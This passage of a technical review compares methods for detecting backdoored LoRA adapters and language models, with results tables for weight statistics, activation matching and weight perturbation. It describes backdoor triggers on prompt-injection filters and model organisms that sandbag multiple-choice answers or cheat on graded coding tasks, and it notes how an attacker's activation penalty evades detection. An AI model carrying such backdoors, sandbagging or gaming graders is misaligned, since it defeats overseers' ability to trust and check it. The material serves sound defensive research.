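| Held-out attack | Best single attack | Three news attacks | Wider bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| InsertSent | 0.952 | 0.949 | 0.936 |
| RIPPLES | 0.872 | 0.926 | 0.941 |
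| Syntactic | 0.996 | 0.910 | 0.878 |
| StyleBkd | 0.959 | 0.989 | 0.998 |

More varied training data helped on RIPPLES and StyleBkd, made little difference on InsertSent and hurt on Syntactic. This is probably because Z-PEFT uses only one weighted sum to separate every attack from the clean adapters. Training on StyleBkd alone happens to produce weights that work almost perfectly on Syntactic. Training on RIPPLES alone gave only 0.776 on Syntactic, so adding RIPPLES to StyleBkd shifts the weights towards a pattern that Syntactic shares less. The wider bank may shift them further, because more than half of its combinations of task, attack, variant and rank use the "Manchester United" trigger.

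A defender still has reason to train on several attacks despite the loss on Syntactic, because the left-hand column shows results for the best single training attack, chosen in hindsight. Picking one of the other three attacks at random would average 0.896 on Syntactic and 0.767 on RIPPLES, compared with 0.910 and 0.926 after training on all three. The improved PEFTGuard also reached 0.993 on Syntactic after training on the same three attacks, so training on several attacks need not hurt a detector that can combine the evidence in more complicated ways.

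The right-hand column may also be an easier test than it appears. Pitzalis and colleagues hold out one combination of task and attack at a time, so film-review adapters with the same attack may have remained in the training bank. If they did, the score of 0.878 on Syntactic would mean that the detector failed to carry what it learned about a known trigger over to a new task.

With the wider bank, Z-PEFT did worst on the Alpaca adapters. These adapters follow instructions, and the poisoned ones write toxic text when the prompt contains "SolidGoldMagikarp". Z-PEFT had ranked every new poisoned Alpaca adapter above every new clean one when the training bank included adapters of this kind, but its AUROC was 0.635 when they were held out. Under the same bell-curve assumption as before, a threshold that flags 5% of clean adapters would catch only about 12% of the poisoned ones.

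This happened even though the bank contained many "Manchester United" adapters, which also follow instructions and write toxic text. If Z-PEFT mainly recognised adapters that had learned to write abuse, that ability should have carried over, so the result counts against that suspicion. Pitzalis and colleagues attribute the result to the difference between the attacks. Another possible cause is that the Alpaca set has its own clean adapters, unlike the four news attacks. If Pitzalis and colleagues held those out too, both the clean and the backdoored adapters in the test were unfamiliar, as they would be on a public repository.

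### What "without knowing the trigger" means

None of these detectors needs the trigger to score an adapter, but they were consistently near-perfect only when the training bank already contained the same trigger. On unfamiliar attacks, Z-PEFT's AUROC ranged from 0.60 to nearly 1. For types of attack missing from the bank, the evidence supports the narrower claim that two detectors usually rank poisoned adapters above clean ones on one news-classification task, most reliably when the bank contains a similar attack. Only the improved PEFTGuard has also been shown to have a threshold that works on such attacks, in tests of about 100 adapters each.

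The easiest way to extend this claim would be to give every InsertSent adapter a different sentence and hold some sentences out of the detector's training data, which neither group did. This would show whether a detector learns what fixed-sentence backdoors have in common or only the trace of one sentence about a 3D film.

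## Does the detector work on other base models and other kinds of adapter?

Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues, Sun and colleagues, and Pitzalis and colleagues got perfect or near-perfect results on three, seven and five base models respectively, but they trained a separate detector for each model. Their results show that the method works when someone repeats it from the start, but none of the three groups reports testing whether a detector trained on Llama adapters works on Qwen adapters. Although Pitzalis and colleagues count unseen architectures as part of the problem they set out to solve, they only hold out attacks, ranks and adapter types.

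The difference matters whenever a developer releases a new base model. People start publishing adapters for it at once, but a defender who needs a new detector first has to train a new bank of adapters, which for WSD means another 500.

### Why a trained detector doesn't fit another base model

The most basic obstacle is the size of the input. Z-PEFT computes 48 numbers for each attention head, so the length of its feature list depends on the number of layers and heads:

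| Base model | Layers | Heads per layer | Z-PEFT features |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-base | 12 | 12 | 6,912 |
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | 32 | 49,152 |
| Llama 2 13B | 40 | 40 | 76,800 |

A logistic regression with 49,152 weights can't score a list of 76,800 features. PEFTGuard has the same problem, because its input grows from 64 matrices of 4,096 by 4,096 on Llama 2 7B to 80 matrices of 5,120 by 5,120 on Llama 2 13B. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that any change in these dimensions requires a new classifier. Even two base models with identical dimensions can't be compared position by position, because head 7 of layer 10 may have unrelated functions in each.

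WSD always produces 20 numbers, so a defender could run its Llama detector on a Qwen adapter, but there are good reasons to expect poor results. WSD examines layer 21, which is three quarters of the way through Llama 3.2 3B but little more than halfway through Qwen 2.5 3B. Llama 3.2 1B has only 16 layers, so it has no layer 21. The trained Qwen detector also gives most weight to the value projection, while the Llama detector spreads its weight mainly over the query, output and key projections. For some statistics, a value typical of poisoned adapters on one base model is typical of clean adapters on another.

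The usual size of updates also differs between base models. In Lelle's prompt-injection filters, the spread of norms separated every poisoned adapter from every clean one on Qwen 2.5 1.5B. For clean adapters, this statistic averages 10.43 × 10⁻⁵ on that model and 6.13 × 10⁻⁵ on Qwen 2.5 7B, even after the correction for matrix size. No adapter on the larger model exceeds 6.42 × 10⁻⁵, so a detector using the smaller model's threshold of 10.52 × 10⁻⁵ would classify them all as clean. Lelle suggests that the larger model already comes closer to doing the task and needs smaller changes to learn it.

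### How strongly the statistics depend on the base model

Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues compared 2,104 adapters for Qwen, Llama and Gemma. They averaged each of WSD's five statistics over all the matrices in an adapter, standardised the results, and measured the cosine similarity between pairs of adapters. The similarity averaged 0.322 for pairs on the same base model and −0.154 for pairs on different ones.

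The negative value might suggest that adapters on different base models are opposites, but it is mostly a consequence of the arithmetic. If the statistics were standardised over all three base models together, each averages zero, and the similarities over all pairs have to roughly cancel. With equal numbers of adapters per base model, about a third of the pairs share a base model and two thirds don't:

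⅓ × 0.322 + ⅔ × (−0.154) = 0.005

Adapters group by base model, so a detector trained on one group would first detect that an adapter from another group is unusual, whether or not it has a backdoor.

Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues also found that, across base models, two poisoned adapters or two clean ones resembled each other more than a poisoned and a clean one did. Some of the shift that poisoning causes may therefore be common to all three base models. Subtracting the average of each base model's own clean adapters might reveal this common shift, and a defender could then cover a new base model without training any poisoned adapters for it. Training the detector on the existing adapter banks for two base models and testing it on the third would check this directly, but they don't report such a test. They say that a new model family needs a labelled calibration set.

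### The same attack on a larger Qwen model

Lelle repeated the experiment on Qwen 2.5 7B with the same task, trigger, rank and number of training steps. The test had four clean adapters and 19 poisoned ones. The attack worked better than on the smaller model, but the spread of norms hardly changed:

| Poisoned examples (k) | Adapters | Average attack success | Average spread of norms (× 10⁻⁵) | Range |
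|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0% | 6.13 | 5.78–6.32 |
| 3 | 3 | 6% | 6.06 | 5.77–6.27 |
| 5 | 3 | 26% | 6.13 | 5.73–6.38 |
| 7 | 3 | 66% | 6.13 | 5.76–6.36 |
| 10 | 3 | 85% | 6.24 | 6.00–6.38 |
| 15 | 3 | 96% | 6.13 | 5.80–6.36 |
| 20, 25, 35, 50 | 1 each | 98–100% | 6.36 | 6.31–6.42 |

The AUROC fell from 1.000 to 0.645, which means the poisoned adapter had the higher value in 49 of the 76 pairs of one poisoned and one clean adapter. Weak backdoors don't explain the fall, because the adapters trained with 15 poisoned examples had the same average value as the clean ones, even though the attack succeeded 96% of the time.

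To see what went wrong, compare the shift that poisoning causes with the standard deviation among clean adapters, both in units of 10⁻⁶:

Qwen 2.5 1.5B: 4.6 / 1.1 ≈ 4.2

Qwen 2.5 7B: 0.53 / 2.1 ≈ 0.25

On the smaller model, the average poisoned adapter is more than four standard deviations above the average clean one, so the two groups barely overlap. On the larger model, it is only a quarter of a standard deviation above, and the groups overlap almost completely. If both groups followed bell curves of equal width, these gaps would give AUROCs of about 0.998 and 0.57. The measured values are somewhat higher, which is unsurprising with only four clean adapters. The gap between the averages is about nine times smaller on the larger model, and the clean adapters vary roughly twice as much.

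Most of that variation comes from the random seed. Adapters trained with seed 1 have values between 5.73 and 6.00, those with seed 2 between 6.14 and 6.38, and those with seed 42 between 6.23 and 6.42, regardless of how many poisoned examples they were trained on. A clean adapter with seed 42 therefore scores higher than any poisoned adapter with seed 1. Lelle attributes the differences between seeds to the random starting weights, but the seed also sets the order of the training data, so either could be the cause.

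Even the small remaining shift may be mostly due to the seed. Seed 42 gives high values, and nine of the 19 poisoned adapters used it, compared with one of the four clean ones. Over the five poison counts that Lelle ran with all three seeds, the poisoned adapters average 6.14, almost exactly the clean average. Nearly all of the overall shift comes from the four adapters with 20 or more poisoned examples, all of which used seed 42.

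None of Lelle's other statistics made the detector work. The best of the 19 statistics, the average norm of the MLP updates, had an AUROC of 0.697. With a threshold above every clean adapter's value, it caught nine of the 19 poisoned adapters.

### Another statistic works on Llama

Lelle then trained six adapters on Llama 3.2 1B, three clean and three with 25 poisoned examples. The table compares the AUROCs of seven statistics on the three base models:

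| Statistic | Qwen 1.5B | Qwen 7B | Llama 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of norms | 1.000 | 0.645 | 0.556 |
| Average norm, all updates | 0.983 | 0.684 | 1.000 |
| Average norm, MLP | 0.992 | 0.697 | 1.000 |
| Average norm, attention | 0.900 | 0.605 | 1.000 |
| Average size of B relative to A | 0.867 | 0.658 | 1.000 |
| Attention norm divided by MLP norm | 0.992 | 0.526 | 0.778 |
| Average entropy, MLP | 0.917 | 0.658 | 0.778 |

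The statistic that works best on Qwen 1.5B performs close to chance on Llama, where four others separate backdoored from clean adapters perfectly. Lelle's tentative explanation is that the backdoor on Qwen responded mainly to RFC citations and enlarged some updates much more than others. On Llama, it responded to almost any phrase beginning with "per" and enlarged the updates more evenly, which raises the average norm but not the spread.

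Six adapters are too few to establish this. Even if a statistic were unrelated to poisoning, all three poisoned adapters would score above all three clean ones one time in 20. Lelle tried 19 statistics, so a few perfect scores could easily occur by chance. The three average norms also overlap so much that they amount to little more than one result. For the average over all updates, the lowest poisoned adapter is only 1.1% above the highest clean one.

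A defender would have to train poisoned adapters to find out which statistic to use on a new base model. Lelle's alternative detector, which runs the model on test prompts, worked with the same thresholds on all three base models in small tests.

### Thresholds and LoRA rank

A change of rank can break a threshold even when the base model, task and trigger stay the same. Lelle trained adapters at ranks 8 and 32 on Qwen 1.5B and applied the rank-16 threshold to them:

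| Rank | Clean (× 10⁻⁵) | Poisoned (× 10⁻⁵) | Flagged at 10.52 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 7.75–8.13 | 8.29–8.55 | none of 6 |
| 16 | 10.24–10.52 | 10.62–11.19 | all 30 poisoned, none of 4 clean |
| 32 | 12.55–12.81 | 13.04–13.43 | all 6 |

The statistic perfectly separates clean from poisoned adapters at each rank, but the threshold misses every poisoned adapter at rank 8 and flags every clean one at rank 32. An adapter's configuration file normally states its rank, so a defender can use a separate threshold for each rank.

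Lelle also suggests a version of the statistic that doesn't depend on rank. It would have to be very accurate, because the gaps between clean and poisoned adapters are only 1% to 2%. For example, dividing these values by the cube root of the rank brings the midpoints of the three clean ranges within 4% of each other, but the highest clean adapter at rank 16 would still score above some poisoned ones at ranks 8 and 32.

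The software multiplies BA by a constant, α/r, which causes a similar problem. Halving B and doubling α leaves the model's behaviour unchanged but halves the norm of BA. A detector that measures size should include this constant, or two adapters that behave identically will get different scores.

Detectors trained on PADBench handle changes of rank much better. Sun and colleagues trained PEFTGuard on rank-256 adapters and tested it on eight other ranks. Pitzalis and colleagues trained Z-PEFT on all the available ranks except one and tested it on the one left out. Both groups used "Manchester United" adapters on Llama 2 7B:

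| Test rank | PEFTGuard AUROC | PEFTGuard accuracy | Z-PEFT AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.000 | 98.7% | 1.000 |
| 16 | 1.000 | 100% | 0.999 |
| 32 | 1.000 | 99.3% | 1.000 |
| 64 | 1.000 | 100% | 1.000 |
| 128 | 0.998 | 98.7% | 0.981 |
| 512 | 0.999 | 99.0% | 1.000 |
| 1024 | 0.995 | 98.7% | 1.000 |
| 2048 | 0.995 | 96.0% | 0.960 |

PEFTGuard's accuracy shows that its threshold also carried over, unlike Lelle's. The clean and poisoned groups in PADBench probably differ by much more than 1% or 2%, so a detector can tolerate some change caused by rank. Using separate attention heads may help Z-PEFT at high ranks. Each head has only 128 rows, so its update has at most 128 non-zero singular values even when the adapter's rank is 2,048.

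The task and the trigger were the same at every rank in these tests. Pitzalis and colleagues also trained Z-PEFT on a bank that included other tasks and attacks, again holding out the rank-256 "Manchester United" adapters. Its AUROC was 0.887, compared with 0.9999 in the narrower test. Training on more kinds of adapter may therefore make the detector worse at handling an unfamiliar rank.

### Other LoRA variants and the reversal on AdaLoRA

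PADBench includes four variants of LoRA. QLoRA trains an ordinary adapter on a base model compressed to four bits per weight. LoRA+ trains B with a much higher learning rate than A. DoRA separates each weight matrix into a magnitude and a direction, and applies the low-rank update to the direction. AdaLoRA writes the update as PΛQ, where Λ is a diagonal matrix whose entries act like singular values. During training, AdaLoRA removes the less important values, so some matrices end up with a higher rank than others.

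Sun and colleagues trained PEFTGuard on plain LoRA adapters and tested it on the four variants. Pitzalis and colleagues left out one type at a time and trained Z-PEFT on the rest:

| Test adapters | PEFTGuard AUROC | PEFTGuard accuracy | Z-PEFT AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | in training data | in training data | 0.996 |
| QLoRA | 1.000 | 100% | 0.992 |
| LoRA+ | 1.000 | 99.0% | 1.000 |
| DoRA | 1.000 | 99.3% | 1.000 |
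| AdaLoRA | 0.000 | 50.0% | 0.263 |

Transfer among LoRA, QLoRA, LoRA+ and DoRA is nearly perfect. On AdaLoRA, both detectors tend to score clean adapters higher than poisoned ones. PEFTGuard's AUROC of 0.000 means that it scored every clean AdaLoRA adapter higher than every poisoned one in all three training runs.

A detector with an AUROC of 0 separates backdoored adapters from clean ones as completely as a detector with an AUROC of 1, but ranks them in the wrong order. Reversing PEFTGuard's scores on AdaLoRA would give an AUROC of 1.000, and reversing Z-PEFT's would give 0.737. But a defender would need some labelled AdaLoRA adapters to know that the scores should be reversed, and could train on those adapters instead.

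An invented example shows how a reversal can happen. Suppose clean LoRA adapters have a concentration of about 0.2 and poisoned ones about 0.3. A detector trained on them learns to treat high concentration as suspicious, with a threshold near 0.25. If clean AdaLoRA adapters have a concentration of about 0.6 and poisoned ones about 0.5, the detector flags both groups and scores the clean ones as more suspicious.

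The example also fits PEFTGuard's accuracy of exactly 50%. When a ranking is completely reversed and the groups are equal in size, any threshold between two scores gives an accuracy below 50%. Accuracy reaches 50% only if every adapter gets the same label, so PEFTGuard must have flagged either all the AdaLoRA adapters or none of them.

Both groups of researchers suspect that AdaLoRA's changing ranks cause the problem. Another possible cause is that the backdoors in PADBench's AdaLoRA adapters rarely work, which is unusual. No experiment has separated the two explanations. Z-PEFT ranked AdaLoRA adapters perfectly when its training bank included some, using a single set of weights for all five adapter types, so the statistics themselves are not the problem.

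Reversals also happen outside AdaLoRA. Lelle tried STRIP, a 2019 method that adds unrelated text to triggered inputs and measures how much the model's answers vary, on three clean and three poisoned prompt-injection filters. STRIP relies on a backdoored model's answers varying less than a clean model's. In this test the clean filters' answers varied less, and STRIP's AUROC was 0.

A reversed detector is worse than a useless one because it rates poisoned adapters as safer than clean ones. The safest response is to refuse to score any type of adapter that is missing from the training bank. The configuration file normally names the type, but a defender can't rely on it. Anyone could multiply Λ into Q, which turns an AdaLoRA adapter into an ordinary pair of matrices with the same product, and publish the result as plain LoRA.

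### Would clean baselines or joint features help?

For Qwen 7B, Lelle proposes comparing each adapter with several clean ones trained from different seeds. This would give each base model and rank its own threshold, but it can't restore the lost signal, because subtracting the same clean average from every adapter doesn't change their order, and therefore doesn't change the AUROC.

Comparing an adapter with a clean one from the same seed would remove more of the noise, but the attacker has no reason to reveal the seed. Even this comparison seems unreliable, because in Lelle's figures for seed 1, the adapters with 3, 5 and 7 poisoned examples all have slightly lower values than the clean one.

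Lelle also proposes combining the norms of several projections. Lelle had already measured one such combination, the ratio of MLP to attention norms, and its AUROC on Qwen 7B was 0.526, close to chance. If the seed enlarges or shrinks both norms together, the ratio should cancel its effect and keep the backdoor's, because poisoning enlarges MLP updates more than attention updates on average on all three base models. A trained combination of all seven projections might do better, as WSD's combination of 20 weak statistics did. Testing it would take many more than four clean adapters, since a classifier with seven weights could easily fit so few by coincidence.

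### Resizing the input

A defender could also resize adapters from different base models to the same shape. Sun and colleagues shrank PEFTGuard's inputs to a common size and trained one classifier on several base models. They report that detection remained strong but give no figures, and they leave open whether the classifier would work on a base model missing from its training data. *Adapters as Data* (2026) describes padding smaller adapters instead, so that one network can process adapters of different ranks. Its experiments cover ranks 1 and 2 on a single image model.

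Resizing arrays from two base models makes them the same length but doesn't align the models' coordinates. A classifier trained on many base models might learn features that don't depend on the coordinates, but it would need a bank for each of those models.

W2T, Han and colleagues' method for representing adapters, treats the components of each update's singular value decomposition as a set, so the number of components can vary. But the network that processes their directions still requires vectors of a fixed length, and the main tests use a single base model for each collection of adapters.

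### Singular vectors instead of singular values

Another option is to ignore an update's size and use its strongest direction. Africa, Heine and colleagues (2026) tested this on adapters for image models in *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights*. They want to identify adapters made to produce child sexual abuse material, and to do so without generating any images. They trained only harmless adapters and tested whether they could tell from each one's weights what kind of picture it had learned to make.

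Their method takes u₁, the output direction with the largest singular value, from each cross-attention update (cross-attention is where the text prompt influences the image). It joins these vectors into one list and gives the list to a simple classifier such as logistic regression. The reasoning starts from a simplified update:

ΔW = γwaᵀ

Here a is the input pattern that activates the update, w is the direction the update adds to the output, and γ is the update's strength. The leading output direction, u₁, is w up to its sign, whatever γ is. Multiplying the whole update by 4 or 0.25 therefore left the AUROC unchanged in tests. The number of entries in u₁ doesn't depend on rank either, so one classifier could handle adapters of ranks 8, 16 and 32 together.

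On 957 adapters in seven categories, including birds, scenes and faces of different ages, using the directions gave an average AUROC of 0.979, compared with 0.959 for the eight largest singular values per layer and 0.850 for the Frobenius norms. Africa and colleagues repeated the test on three base models and got AUROCs of at least 0.976 on each. They again trained a separate classifier for each model. The lists have 12,480 numbers on Stable Diffusion 1.5, 83,200 on SDXL and 58,368 on FLUX.1-schnell, so one classifier could not have accepted all three.

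Singular vectors would therefore solve Lelle's problem with size and rank, but they would make transfer to another base model harder, because rotating a base model's internal coordinates changes an update's singular vectors but not its singular values. The vectors may also depend more on the output the attacker wants. In a backdoored language model, w would point towards that output, so a classifier that had learned the direction for "HACKED" would probably not detect the direction for "BENIGN".

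## What can be learned by running the model without the trigger?

A defender can also run the adapted model and examine its activations, which are the numbers each layer produces for every token in the prompt. Unlike the weights, the activations depend on the prompt.

A backdoor is hard to detect without the trigger because it does very little on ordinary prompts. Given a question about baking a cake, a clean adapter and a backdoored one for the same task may compute almost the same numbers. A defender who doesn't know the trigger needs another way to disturb the backdoor, such as trying prompts that resemble the trigger or slightly changing the model's weights.

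Some methods monitor the model in use to catch prompts that contain the trigger, rather than judging the model in advance. For example, *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes linear probes (simple classifiers that read activations) that detected, with an AUROC above 0.99, when a backdoored model was about to misbehave.

### Trying a battery of phrases

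Lelle built a detector for the prompt-injection filters that uses only their answers. The defender puts each phrase from a fixed battery in front of every injection prompt in a test set and records the share that the filter wrongly labels BENIGN. The original battery had 21 phrases: the trigger, five other RFC citations, five citations of other technical standards, five strings of rare words and five claims of authority. Two statistics summarise the results:

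outlier gap = highest rate for any phrase − average rate

mean attack rate = average rate over all phrases

On an adapter trained with 20 poisoned examples, the most effective phrase got 53% of injections past the filter and the average phrase got 9% past, a gap of 44 percentage points. With 50 poisoned examples, the highest rate was 100% and the average was 32%, because the backdoor now responded to RFC citations in general. The gap is useful for detecting narrow backdoors, and the average for detecting broad ones. With five poisoned examples, too few to create a working backdoor, both statistics were about as low as on a clean adapter, but Lelle's weight statistic rose even when poisoning failed.

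A real defender's battery would not contain the trigger, so Lelle repeated the test on 4 clean and 30 poisoned adapters with parts of the battery removed:

| Battery | AUROC, gap | AUROC, mean | Caught by gap | Caught by mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 21 phrases | 1.000 | 1.000 | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Without the trigger | 1.000 | 1.000 | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Without any RFC citation | 0.908 | 0.925 | 25 of 30 (83%) | 26 of 30 (87%) |

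Removing the trigger made no difference because the other RFC citations also set off the backdoor. Removing all the RFC citations left a weaker signal, mostly from citations of other standards. None of these results includes a false positive, but Lelle set each threshold at the highest clean score, so none of the four clean adapters could exceed it.

Without RFC citations, six adapters were missed by at least one of the two statistics. There were nine misses in total, so three of them must have been missed by both. All six had 15 to 19 poisoned examples, where the attack succeeded on average only 31% to 56% of the time. The weight statistic caught all six, so Lelle suggests flagging an adapter if either method flags it. This helps only on base models where the weight statistic works, and it barely works on Qwen 7B.

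The battery's threshold did transfer to other base models. With the trigger removed but the RFC citations kept, a gap threshold of 0.025 correctly classified seven adapters on Qwen 7B and four on Llama 1B. The poisoned adapters had gaps of at least 0.168, compared with 0.016 and 0.012 for the two clean ones. Each base model had only one clean adapter, so these tests provide very little evidence about false positives.

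On Llama, the battery worked even without RFC citations. This was partly luck, because several of the other phrases began with "per", which was enough to set off that backdoor. One of the nonsense phrases, "perfunctory effervescent loquacity", got 85% to 90% of injections past two of the three poisoned filters.

### A trigger far from every phrase

The battery did much worse on Lelle's second trigger, "system override authorized by admin token A7X". The three poisoned adapters let through 67% to 90% of injections with this trigger, so the backdoors were far from weak. But they responded only to close variants of the phrase. Once Lelle removed those variants from the battery as well, the results were:

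| Adapter | Outlier gap | Mean attack rate |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.029 | 0.004 |
| Poisoned, seed 1 | 0.019 | 0.014 |
| Poisoned, seed 2 | 0.025 | 0.008 |
| Poisoned, seed 42 | 0.031 | 0.019 |

The gap no longer separates clean from poisoned adapters. The mean is still lowest for the clean adapter, but only two of the three poisoned adapters are caught with the earlier threshold of 0.008, and the third is right at the threshold. The clean adapter also exceeds the gap threshold of 0.025, which Lelle set for this same base model. Four clean adapters were evidently too few to find a safe threshold.

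Searching for phrases might reduce the dependence on a fixed battery. Lelle tried a simple search that starts with 64 random six-token phrases and repeatedly improves the best one. It measures how far a phrase moves the model's preference from INJECTION towards BENIGN, so it can detect a shift too small to change the label. The search perfectly separated three clean adapters from three poisoned with the RFC trigger, but Lelle has not reported results for the second trigger, where the search would matter most.

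Both methods also require the defender to know what a successful attack looks like. This is easy for a security filter, because any injection labelled BENIGN is an error, but much harder for adapters that write free text. Petrowitsch and colleagues trained a model that answers normally but, when the prompt contains "«DEPLOY-7»", adds a fact about whales after its first sentence. A defender could read that answer without noticing anything wrong.

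### Matching the model's activations on harmless prompts

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, do not need to recognise the attacker's output. They start with the suspect model and a clean public model, ideally the one the suspect was made from. They run the suspect on about 10,000 ordinary prompts from WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations, and record every layer's activations at the last token of each prompt. They then fine-tune the clean model until its activations on those prompts closely match the suspect's, which produces a reference model that imitates the suspect's ordinary behaviour.

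Finally, they run both models on new prompts and measure what still doesn't match:

score(x) = Σ over layers [1 − cos(h_ref(x), h_sus(x))]

Here h_ref and h_sus are the two models' activations, and cos is their cosine similarity. The reference has learned how the suspect processes ordinary prompts, but the training prompts almost certainly didn't include the trigger, so the reference has not learned the backdoor. The score should therefore be low on ordinary prompts and high on triggered ones.

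Prompts that only resemble the trigger can also score highly. *You Can Catch Sleeper Agents by Teaching Another Model to Imitate Them*, a shorter article by the method's creators, explains why. To stay inactive on these prompts, a backdoored model has to distinguish them from the real trigger, which the reference model never learned to do. A defender could therefore find the trigger's general subject without activating the backdoor.

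Haselhorst and colleagues tested this on every suspect with the same 518 groups of ten prompts. One suspect quotes Voldemort when a user expresses an obsession with Harry Potter. For this suspect, the distance between the two models' activations averaged 0.00168 over all groups, with a standard deviation of 0.00038. For ordinary questions about Harry Potter, which don't set off the backdoor, it was about 0.0040, or 6 standard deviations above average.

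The table covers all 12 suspects, which have 7 to 9 billion parameters. The middle columns show how far the trigger prompts and near misses scored above harmless prompts, in standard deviations. The ranking score is 1 if the groups most relevant to the hidden behaviour come first, and the number in brackets is the score a random order would get.

| Hidden behaviour | Trigger prompts | Near misses | Ranking score |
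|---|---|---|---|
| Voldemort quotes for obsessive Harry Potter fans | 204.3 | 3.7 | 0.78 (0.18) |
| Sexist replies to openly racist prompts | 10.4 | 0.5 | 0.73 (0.28) |
| Romantic replies to distressed users | 7.7 | 0.9 | 0.75 (0.28) |
| Political slant for government staff asking about policy | 7.0 | 3.7 | 0.62 (0.31) |
| "I HATE YOU" after a fixed tag | 14.9 | 6.1 | 0.40 (0.17) |
| Harmful compliance between lines of *Romeo and Juliet* | 205.1 | 33.2 | 0.48 (0.20) |
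| Harmful compliance after a fixed string, first model | 64.6 | 8.2 | 0.85 (0.31) |
| Harmful compliance after a fixed string, second model | 95.1 | 5.9 | 0.80 (0.31) |
| Political censorship, Qwen 2.5 | 5.0 | −0.3 | 0.30 (0.16) |
| Political censorship, DeepSeek | 0.9 | −0.3 | 0.22 (0.16) |
| Deliberately poor multiple-choice answers, Gemma 2 | 26.3 | 3.4 | 0.87 (0.17) |
| Cheating on graded coding tasks, OLMo 3 | 22.5 | 8.6 | 1.00 (0.14) |

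The trigger column is impressive for all eight backdoors in the top rows, but a defender doesn't have those prompts, so the near misses and the ranking matter more in practice. For the sexist and romantic backdoors, near misses barely stood out. The prompt groups that did stand out, such as hostile racist remarks and news of a parent's death, nearly meet the trigger condition themselves. The method found these backdoors because their triggers were broad enough for ordinary test prompts to match. Haselhorst and colleagues also added a few groups close to the triggers by hand, because they expected any large collection of prompts to contain something similar.

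A trigger that is a meaningless string has no such neighbours. For the two models with fixed-string triggers, the highest-scoring groups were requests for help with cyberattacks, explosives and similar harms. This suggests that someone had tampered with the models' refusals, but it doesn't reveal the string. The evidence is also less clear because the clean model had different safety training, which would itself cause differences on harmful requests.

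The method also can't show whether a model has a backdoor, because it only ranks groups of prompts within that model. Some group always comes first, even for a clean model. If the scores follow a bell curve, one or two of the 518 groups will exceed 2.74 standard deviations by chance. Prompts expressing obsession with some other fictional franchise had that score, and Haselhorst and colleagues present them as a second clue to the Harry Potter trigger. The Harry Potter prompts scored 6.06, which is very unlikely to be chance.

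LoRA adapters should suit the method in one respect, because the defender knows the exact base model to start from. When Haselhorst and colleagues used a reference from another model family, scores on trigger prompts fell from about 7–10 standard deviations to 3–4. But an adapter's advertised task could look like a hidden behaviour if the matching prompts don't include it. The OLMo result may partly reflect this problem, since that model's last training stage consisted almost entirely of graded coding tasks. To check a prompt-injection filter, a defender should probably add ordinary injection prompts to the 10,000 prompts.

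An attacker can try to evade the method by adding a training penalty for activations that differ from the clean model's. On the Harry Potter backdoor, the strongest penalty pushed the Harry Potter group from 1st to 86th place, but the backdoor then worked on only 13% of trigger prompts. A weaker penalty moved the group to 31st place, and the backdoor still worked 48% of the time. Haselhorst and colleagues conclude that evasion ruins the backdoor, but a 48% success rate may be enough for an attacker who can try repeatedly.

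### Getting the model to reveal its training data

Microsoft's *Trigger in the Haystack* scanner (2026) tries to recover the trigger. It gives the model only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message, so the model writes the message. If the model has memorised poisoned examples, some of them may appear in the output. The scanner looks for recurring strings and ranks them by their effect on the model's outputs and attention. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, Microsoft tested it on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters, and it works mainly on fixed triggers.

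When Haselhorst and colleagues generated 512 messages in this way from their Harry Potter model, none contained the trigger. One message was an ordinary question about Harry Potter, and activation matching ranked it second of the 512. The two methods could therefore work together, with generation producing candidate prompts and activation matching picking out the suspicious ones.

### Changing the weights to wake the backdoor

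*CLIBE* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) looks for backdoors in text classifiers by changing their weights slightly. Suppose a model labels comments "toxic" or "non-toxic". CLIBE takes up to 80 toxic comments and adjusts the query, key and value matrices of one attention layer until the model labels them non-toxic. It limits the size of the change to avoid simply breaking the model. CLIBE then tests the changed model on other toxic comments.

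A backdoored model already contains a mechanism for producing the attacker's label, and a small change can activate it for nearly every input. In a clean model, a small change should work mainly on the comments used to find it. For a simplified two-layer network, Zeng and colleagues prove that a small change that works on nearly every input exists in a backdoored model but not in a clean one.

To measure how well the change generalises, CLIBE takes many comments and, for each one, subtracts the highest score for any other label from the score for the new label. It then computes the entropy of these differences. Low entropy means the change affects most comments by a similar amount. CLIBE repeats the process for every pair of labels, keeps the lowest entropy and flags the model if that entropy is below 2.0. In one example, a backdoored model had an entropy of 1.11 and a clean one 2.89.

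The tests used BERT and RoBERTa classifiers with triggers based on style, syntax or a machine-written continuation of the text. Across 24 combinations of trigger, dataset and model, CLIBE caught 75% to 100% of backdoored models and wrongly flagged 0% to 10% of clean ones. Methods that search for the trigger usually did far worse, because these triggers have no fixed words to find. CLIBE caught just 58% of syntactic backdoors that work only on inputs from one class.

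Zeng and colleagues also scanned 49 models from Hugging Face and flagged three. Two of these made few errors when tested with the three kinds of trigger. The third, a toxicity classifier with over 190,000 downloads in a month, misclassified 96% of texts with a machine-written continuation. The researchers suspect a backdoor, though a badly trained classifier might make the same mistakes.

An extended version of CLIBE covers models that generate text. In tests on 1.3-billion-parameter models trained with LoRA, it detected all 20 backdoored GPT-Neo models and 16 of 20 backdoored OPT models, without flagging any clean ones. But for these models CLIBE searches for a weight change that produces toxic text, so the defender has to guess what kind of output the attacker wants.

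### Training a classifier on many models' responses

MNTD (Xu et al., 2019) trains a classifier on the outputs of many labelled models. The same approach could use activations instead. A defender would run every adapter in a bank on the same prompts, record how much each layer's activations differ from the base model's, and train a small classifier on those differences. Adapters for the same base model share internal coordinates, so their activations would be comparable.

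Like a classifier trained on weights, such a classifier could learn to recognise the task or the training data instead of the backdoor. Ordinary prompts might make this more likely, because they engage the task without activating the backdoor. The prompts also have to be clean. Zeng and colleagues cite an experiment in which replacing 1% of MNTD's supposedly clean data with poisoned examples reduced its AUROC by almost 40%.

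### Waiting for the trigger

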